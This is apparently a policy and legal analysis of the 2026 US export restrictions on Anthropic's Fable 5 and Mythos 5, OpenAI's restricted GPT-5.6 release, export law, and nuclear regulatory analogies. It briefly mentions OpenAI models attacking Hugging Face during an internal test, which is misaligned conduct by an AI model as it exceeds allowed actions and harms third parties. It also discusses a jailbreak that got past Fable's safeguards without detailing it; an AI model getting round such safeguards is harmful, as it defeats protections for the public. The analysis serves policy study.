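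The evidence favours Anthropic on what the technique produced, but that doesn't fully answer the government's concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the flaws Fable found matter less than the much stronger hacking abilities its safeguards are meant to block. If one trick could get past the safeguards, perhaps a better one could reach those abilities. Anthropic replies that this trick only got into a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. Nobody has published a test of whether an attacker could have pushed further, and tests of safeguards can't rule that out in general.

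The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. It did decline to withdraw the model, and it defended that decision publicly. Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw without making the model worse for defenders. Within about two and a half weeks, however, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so she was partly right that a fix would make the model worse. Anthropic could not have built the filter in 90 minutes, but the strongest point in the government's account is that the company could have paused access while it worked on one.

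### How the restriction ended

The government eased the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, citing "significant progress" in their talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks as intense and daily. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. MeriTalk describes the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Access for anyone else still required a licence, and Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

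So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes some sense, because officials can vet a short list of organisations much more easily than the general public. But it makes the original order harder to understand, because a way around Fable's safeguards was not an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from the trusted partners already using it with fewer safeguards.

Lutnick lifted the restriction on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to his letter, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick could reimpose the restriction if circumstances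 changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic's promise about future releases is the broadest of the three. The company agreed to work with the government on releases, though not to seek approval for each new model, and the government decides whether it has done enough. The June executive order doesn't require such cooperation from anyone.

Anthropic published its own, more specific commitments. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff will work alongside them. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised computing power for government research and help with a voluntary industry standard. Some of these commitments continue work it had been doing with the government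 for nearly two years.

Officials did not publicly explain what threat had justified the 90-minute deadline, or why the order had to cover citizens of allied countries. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns by 26 June. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable, or when it first told Anthropic what it had found. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. Another developer trying to avoid the same treatment would have had to work out the rules from a social media post and some leaked letters.

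### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute before June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides went to court over an order restricting government agencies' use of its models. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the designation legally dubious. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, but the lawsuit was still ongoing at the start of July.

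This history makes it hard to tell why the government acted. Officials might have sent the June letter because a jailbreak alarmed them, or because they wanted to punish a company they disliked. Detailed reasons would have helped outsiders tell the difference, but Lutnick gave none. Hegseth then celebrated the restriction, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An unnamed source told Axios that it hadn't helped when Anthropic brought in Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", for a technical review.

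Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order. The blogger Reece (2026) was willing to believe him but thought the general mistrust must have had some influence, which seems about right. There is also some evidence that the order was not purely a vendetta. The government lifted the restriction after less than three weeks, when it could have kept it much longer, and it soon asked for restraint from OpenAI, a company it got on with much better.

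### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. According to The Information, he said that the government had asked for this and that it was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

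The preview began on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. About 20 government-approved companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI's public wording was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and officials gave feedback.

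OpenAI did not place the model in its highest category of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. However, it was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

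The company complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. Altman wrote on X that the process wasn't quite optimal, and he disliked the idea of the government picking OpenAI's customers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further, arguing that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Other critics worried that without published criteria or appeals, officials could favour some companies over others.

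OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after thirteen days of limited access. Fortune (2026) reports that by then Altman was describing a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and pointed to the executive order's ban on mandatory licensing.

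### Voluntary review with a compulsory power behind it

The White House said OpenAI had freely agreed to a request. The agreement plausibly had little to do with Anthropic. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month before 26 June, so the talks started before Lutnick sent his first letter. The request came from two White House offices, while the Commerce Department had imposed the export restriction. OpenAI may also have seen good reasons for caution, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview in April.

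But Lutnick, who had just restricted OpenAI's main competitor, also took part in the talks with OpenAI. Techopedia relays a report that he called Altman and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. If confirmed, this would nearly prove that OpenAI needed permission, but the report is second-hand and deserves little weight on its own. Better evidence comes from an administration official, who told Axios in June that any model at Mythos' level or above would need to go through the administration. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* also quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody grants permission.

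The two cases were legally separate and probably began separately. But by late June, OpenAI had seen the government take a rival's best model off the market in an afternoon. OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway, but it would probably have found it easier to dispute customer-by-customer approval without the Fable restriction.

The time limits in a voluntary framework may not hold in practice. GPT-5.6 spent about a month in government previews and then another thirteen days in limited release. Nobody broke the framework's rules, because it did not exist yet, but the total was well over the thirty days in the June order. Quartz (2026) similarly notes that the list of approved customers went beyond anything the order had asked for.

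Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. It told the government about Fable, let officials test the safeguards and heard no objection. The government still restricted the model three days after launch. A developer in that position may reasonably wonder what it gains from a review. But a government needs some way to act when a serious flaw appears after release, and a voluntary review before release doesn't provide one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair process.

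Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited after the restriction ended. From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone covered by Lutnick's letters, but it restored access only for the American organisations the government had approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with officials about access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

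## Can export controls govern who uses a hosted model?

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even though users of these models never receive the weights. Export law gives the government a fairly good claim to control who gets a model's weights, but a much weaker claim to control who uses a hosted model, and no court has ruled on the weaker claim.

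### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technical information that also have military uses. It does so under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *Part 734*, these rules apply to nearly everything in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world. But an exporter needs a licence only if a more specific rule requires one, and most goods can be exported without one.

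The specific rule is usually an entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code. The first digit stands for a field, such as computers, and the letter stands for a type of item, such as software (D) or technology (E). Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on where the item is going, who will use it and what for. BIS can put a new item in a temporary category, 0Y521, while it works out where the item belongs.

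An export can take place entirely within the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled designs to a French engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The rule applies to technology and source code, but only if the recipient is a "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that lawful US residents don't count as foreign persons, so Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving green-card holders.

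BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often came before broader public rules.

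BIS also needs less agreement from other departments to impose a licence requirement through one of these letters than to grant a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that he didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to send a letter. Those departments do, however, review licence applications.

### The two provisions in the letter

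Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, and on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 Act that deals with emerging technologies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows the bureau to send an is-informed letter about "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence in certain countries. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as more heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. The regulation names organisations such as Russia's GRU, and it narrowly defines military-intelligence use as work on weapons and other listed military items in support of such an organisation.

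A Canadian software company is not part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, so to cover it the government has to argue that the model might be diverted if a Russian officer posed as a Canadian customer or paid a Canadian to pass on the answers. This is plausible. The R Street Institute, which opposed the restriction, points out that users can easily disguise their location and that providers don't ask for their nationality. But the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful online service. It would also apply to Americans who forward answers abroad, whom the letter did not restrict.

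Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some public basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. If true, this would make the military-intelligence ground much more convincing. But the report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

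Applying for a licence was unlikely to help either. BIS reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so it would probably have refused Anthropic a licence for a law firm in Toronto, even though the rule was written with Russian and Chinese spies in mind.

The emerging-technology provision isn't limited to a few countries, but the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* allows these controls only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several agencies to identify the technology together, through a process with a notice and comment period. The government can impose an "interim" control before the full regulations, including by informing a company that it needs a licence, but on a plain reading it can't do so before the technology has been identified.

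In a letter dated 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and requested the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the restriction had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. That is probably right for is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether Lutnick followed the process specific to this provision.

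Kessler was also asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, and he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards.

There is little precedent. An export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald said Commerce had never used its emerging-technology power before. In *Unfinished Business*, Rafaelof (2021) found a long delay in even listing the technologies and little clarity about how officials would choose them.

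The emerging-technology provision also bars the Secretary from controlling anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from economic sanctions. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. That seems right for the military-intelligence regulation, but the emerging-technology provision incorporates the protection by cross-reference. This limit could matter in a future case, though nobody has tested whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

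### Does an answer release the model?

Even if both provisions applied, they would only let Commerce control exports. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Someone who chats with Fable doesn't receive the model in any ordinary sense, so the dispute largely depends on what "release" means.

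Under *§ 734.15 Release*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company releases technology or source code if it lets a foreign person inspect an item that "reveals" the technology or code, or if the two exchange that information in speech or writing. The older definition, in *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014), was looser and counted any visual inspection of American equipment and facilities by foreign nationals, whatever they learned. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained when it changed the definition in 2016 that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

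The regulations also treat source code, which programmers write, differently from object code, which computers run. A company can give object code to a foreigner in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. A user of a hosted model gets less than a recipient of object code, who at least has the program.

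The object-code rule could also complicate controls on weights. People can't read weights the way programmers read source code, and a computer needs them to run the model, so a lawyer might argue that weights are closer to object code. Rozenshtein regards them as the actual item of technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release. That is likely the better view, but a court could disagree.

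In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the view that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that companies have relied on them widely. An advisory opinion has less force than a regulation, and an agency can reverse one. But companies that followed BIS's advice for more than a decade have a fair complaint if it does so in a private letter to one of them.

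Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.) If so, Anthropic could have left Fable running for foreign users, but a company facing criminal penalties would understandably not want to test this.

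The government has not published a full legal argument, so outsiders have had to guess at one. It might start with distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. If those answers let a rival rebuild much of what a model can do, perhaps the provider has gradually released the model.

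Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release, just as the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code one. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so the risk of it might justify requiring a licence for bulk use by a foreign AI laboratory, but not for someone in Ohio who asks Fable to tidy up a contract.

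Rozenshtein also considers treating the dangerous answers themselves as the controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a user asks how to build a controlled hacking tool and the model provides working instructions, the provider has plainly released that answer, so it doesn't matter that the weights stay hidden.

This theory works for some answers, but it is a poor basis for the June letter. Commerce would have to name the controlled items that the answers help people build, and Lutnick named none. Most answers, such as those about contracts or French poetry, are not technology under the regulations. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards let too many of them through, and the two sides never agreed on whether they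 did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has a narrower rule that might fit some cases better, which restricts what Americans may do to support certain foreign military-intelligence users. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, published by BIS, clarified that the rule applies even when no item subject to the export regulations is involved. If Anthropic knew that an account belonged to Russia's GRU, serving it would probably be unlawful support, even if nothing was "released". The Treasury Department could try sanctions instead, which already cover some cloud services in Russia's case. But according to Harvard Law Review, the legal basis for that approach is even weaker, partly because of the protection for informational materials and partly because sanctions law has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

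### Three people and four theories

Suppose a French engineer handles Fable's weights at Anthropic's office in San Francisco, an Indian citizen in Ohio on a work visa uses Fable through a website, and a French customer uses it from Paris. None of them has a green card or works for a military intelligence service. The table shows in which of these cases Anthropic would need a licence under each theory, assuming the government could require one.

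| What the government controls | Engineer with the weights | Customer in Ohio | Customer in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Licence needed, as a deemed export to France | No licence | No licence, unless Anthropic sends a copy of the weights |
| Any use of the model | Licence needed | Licence needed, as a deemed export to India | Licence needed, as an export to France |
| Answers that contain controlled information | Licence needed for those answers | Licence needed for those answers | Licence needed for those answers |
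| Support for foreign military intelligence | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

The control on weights has the best legal support, but in June it would have applied to Anthropic's own staff and not to any ordinary customer. Rozenshtein adds that, over time, the control would make it very difficult for American AI companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

The government can get the result it wanted in June only by treating any use of a hosted model as an export. Doing so would also restrict the most harmless uses and require the provider to know each user's nationality. The R Street Institute goes too far in concluding that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, since a provider can close accounts and the government has long controlled software that anyone can email. But the institute is right that an American could paste a model's answers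 into a message to a foreign friend.

Controlling particular answers is more precise but a bit awkward in practice, because the provider would have to recognise a controlled answer before sending it and then check whether the reader is foreign. A provider that can reliably recognise such answers might as well block them for everyone outside a trusted group, and then it wouldn't need a licence. Such blocking is roughly what Fable's filters are for.

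### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department added model weights to the export control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding all of it.

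Accounts differ on whether BIS ever removed the entry from its regulations. Harvard Law Review writes that BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, but its source is the press release. Just Security writes that Commerce announced it *would* rescind the rule. Mayer Brown, more than a year later, describes a policy of non-enforcement, and Reddie calls the entry "currently not enforced".

A press release can't rescind a regulation; that normally takes a notice in the Federal Register, and none of these accounts cites one. So the control was probably still part of the regulations in June 2026, but unenforced. If so, Commerce could in principle have resumed enforcing it, which would be quicker than writing a new rule.

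The export control entry wouldn't have helped much with Fable, because it covered model weights and not their use. It also left out open-weight models. Published software and technology generally fall outside the export regulations anyway. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definitions in 2016, one commenter called publication by internet posting a "loophole", but BIS confirmed that published material is not subject to the rules, except for some encryption software (*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, 2016).

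Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exception for published software to defend Fable. This seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable but never received a copy. The exception is much more useful to a developer that posts its weights online, since it can then release the whole model worldwide without a licence. A developer that keeps control of its weights may need a licence to let someone in Canada use the model.

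### Congress and the court case

Before the June letter, Congress was considering whether to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and penalise violations.

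The bill is mainly meant to close the "cloud loophole", through which Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips that they are barred from buying. But the House text also covers software and technology, if officials determine that their use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. That could include a hosted model. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* summarises remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from a different location. BIS could therefore probably require a licence for the customer in Paris, and perhaps for the one in Ohio.

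The Senate version may not go as far. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced it in December 2025 to cover access through cloud infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank policy brief, finds the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. A law about rented computing power might not apply to a finished model that customers use through a website. Latham & Watkins report that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. At the end of July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described the legislation as moving through Congress.

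Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. The senators' announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025), says that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access. The bill is only modest evidence, because Congress sometimes clarifies a power that an agency already has. BIS's own advice on cloud services is better evidence.

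Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had Canadian developers working from Canada, and it called the loss of Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)), and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

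Legion needed an argument of that kind because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual judicial review of agency action. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they acted hastily or explained their decision badly.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without a ruling. The government withdrew the restriction on 30 June, and Legion dropped its claims within days (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A short restriction is hard to challenge because it can end before a judge reaches the main question.

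The government lifted the restriction but kept the legal theory behind it. Lutnick said that BIS had evaluated the risk of diversion that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and his notice still referred to deemed exports of the models. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

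### What happened with encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only the intended reader can use it. For much of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed permission from the State Department. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which continued to require licenses.

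The government had tried a voluntary approach first. In 1981, a study group set up after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask them to change or withhold a paper, and they could refuse. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, though the law did not require it to. One of the paper's reviewers then passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

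Under the 2026 framework, as under this scheme, a company can formally refuse but may find it harder to do so in practice. Merkle's paper spread anyway, as an open-weight model would, and the NSA couldn't retrieve it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued on free speech grounds in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his source code was speech and that the compulsory licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided too little supervision by the courts.

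The court withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not settled law, though people often cite it that way. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

These cases help AI developers less than they might hope. Programmers read source code and use it to share ideas, which was a large part of Bernstein's argument, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. A model's answers look more like speech, and American courts recognise a right to receive information. So the customer in Ohio may have a better constitutional argument for receiving those answers than the developer has for distributing its weights. The customer in Paris probably has none, because foreigners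 abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights.

The complaint about discretion applies best here. Lutnick imposed his requirement "until further notice" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), with no published standard for lifting it.

The encryption rules that survived are a compromise with some odd results. The export regulations don't cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they may cover the same code on a disk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* also has a special definition of "export" for encryption code, which covers sending it out of the country or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate in the United States. A foreign customer in Ohio could therefore receive encryption source code without an export taking place, so it is strange to be stricter when the same person asks Fable a question.

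For most commercial encryption, a company now uses a standing exemption called License Exception ENC. It first compares its product with published technical limits. For example, one common type of encryption is controlled if its key, the secret number that unlocks the data, is longer than 56 bits. The company can then classify many ordinary products itself, and at most sends BIS an annual report.

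More sensitive products, such as some chips and network equipment, need a classification request. The company describes the product to BIS and after 30 days may ship it to most customers, even if BIS has not replied. BIS can pause the 30-day period if it needs more information. The exemption doesn't cover embargoed countries or some sales to foreign governments.

This works because an engineer can look up the key length and know before filing whether the rule applies. The company can also plan around the 30 days, and if BIS is too short of staff to respond in that time, it loses its chance to object and the product ships. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could not have known that Fable would need a licence, BIS set no date for a decision, and the answer was no until Lutnick changed his mind.

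AI has no close equivalent to key length, since computing thresholds are only a rough guide to what a model can do. Testers can measure hacking ability directly, though the result may depend on the tools and time they give the model. BIS can also classify an encryption product without judging whether it is safe. Reviewers of an AI model would be asked for something closer to a safety judgement, which they may not be able to reach within 30 days.

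If exporters may proceed when the government doesn't respond, some dangerous products will get through. The government accepted this risk with encryption partly because foreign companies were also selling strong products. Hoefer describes the same choice for AI. A government can restrict only the models that add to what adversaries can already get, or it can restrict every model with a dangerous ability. The first approach spares American companies pointless restrictions but requires officials to keep track of models worldwide. The second is easier to administer and allows earlier action, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

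Releasing a model by default is less risky if it is hosted, because the provider can still withdraw it, which is not possible with a shipped encryption product. A 30-day default might therefore suit hosted models better than it suited encryption. It would suit open-weight models much worse, and export law mostly does not restrict them.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical limits for the models that concern it and publish them in the temporary 0Y521 category. Developers would then know which models concern the government, but they still wouldn't know whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

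## Would a nuclear-style regime fit AI models?

People who want tighter control of AI often point to nuclear technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI tends to cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when asked how to regulate AI, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika republished in Russian. Anthropic's chief executive has compared the strongest models to nuclear material that could be made into a weapon. But "nuclear-style" could mean at least four different systems, and some suit AI much better than others.

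| System | What it controls | Who checks | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Uranium and plutonium | International inspectors | Model weights, or the chips used to train them |
| Licensing and inspection | Reactors and the companies that run them | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Developers and their models |
| Restricted Data | Knowledge about bombs and their materials | The Energy Department and the courts | Training methods |
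| Design basis threat | Security at nuclear plants | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Protection of weights against theft |

### Counting plutonium

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. These safeguards are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by catching misuse of the material early, as Guerra and Khlaaf explain in AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025).

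Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators measure their material and keep accounts, which IAEA inspectors check against what is there. The inspectors count fuel assemblies, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. For example, a plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110. If inspectors find 102, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for.

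The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time needed to turn each material into a weapon.

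The material accounts never balance exactly. A large reprocessing plant can handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also rely on the cameras and seals.

The accounting doesn't work for model weights. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the developer's file unchanged. There is no significant quantity to look for either, because one copy is enough. A developer can log who opens the file and limit how fast data leaves the building. These measures might expose a theft in progress, but they can't verify that nothing has been taken.

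Inspectors could check how companies behave instead of counting weights. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems more promising, though it is closer to regulating a power plant than to IAEA accounting.

An "IAEA for AI" that closely copied the original would also exempt the US and China, the leaders in frontier AI, from mandatory inspection. The treaty recognises them, along with Russia, Britain and France, as nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities that these five volunteer. The IAEA can't close a plant, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the same five states have vetoes.

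### Licences and resident inspectors

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to license and inspect civilian nuclear facilities in the United States. Private companies own most American reactors, so this system is a closer match for AI than nuclear weapons controls are.

A nuclear operator has to demonstrate that it will adequately control risks over the plant's lifetime, according to *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In the voluntary review of AI models, the developer doesn't have to prove anything. The burden is on the government, which has up to thirty days to find a problem.

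An application for a reactor licence includes a long safety analysis of how the plant would handle accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. NRC staff question the analysis, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The licence then limits how the company may run the reactor.

The nuclear process takes years. Southern Nuclear applied in 2008 to build two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. It received the licence in 2012, and the first reactor began commercial operation in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had submitted its successor for government review by early September. In 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, but even that would be far too slow for a model that may be out of date within six months.

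Nuclear law partly solves this problem. Under a rule known as 50.59, a plant's operator can change equipment or procedures without the NRC's approval, unless the change would, for example, raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. A regulator could similarly license an AI developer and let it release routine updates, but require approval for a model with much stronger abilities. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas reactor engineers can usually predict what a new pump will do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be stricter, requiring approval before an advanced model's release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

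The NRC also stations employees, called resident inspectors, at operating plants, usually at least two per site. They walk around the plant, sit in on meetings, read maintenance records and watch the control room. The operator must give them office space and much the same access as its own staff have. The NRC moves them to another site after some years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

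Placing inspectors inside companies is perhaps the most useful practice AI regulators could borrow from nuclear regulation. An inspector could see how the company uses a model before release, whether alarms work and whether managers ignore warnings. Outside testers would miss most of this because they generally see a model for a short time and learn little about the company. The inspector would also be there during internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Since only a handful of companies build frontier models, a few dozen inspectors might be enough, though the government would have to compete with those companies for people who understand the work.

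Resident inspectors miss things too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining holding back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years with inspectors on site. NRC staff had drafted an order in late 2001 to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely out of concern about the cost to the company.

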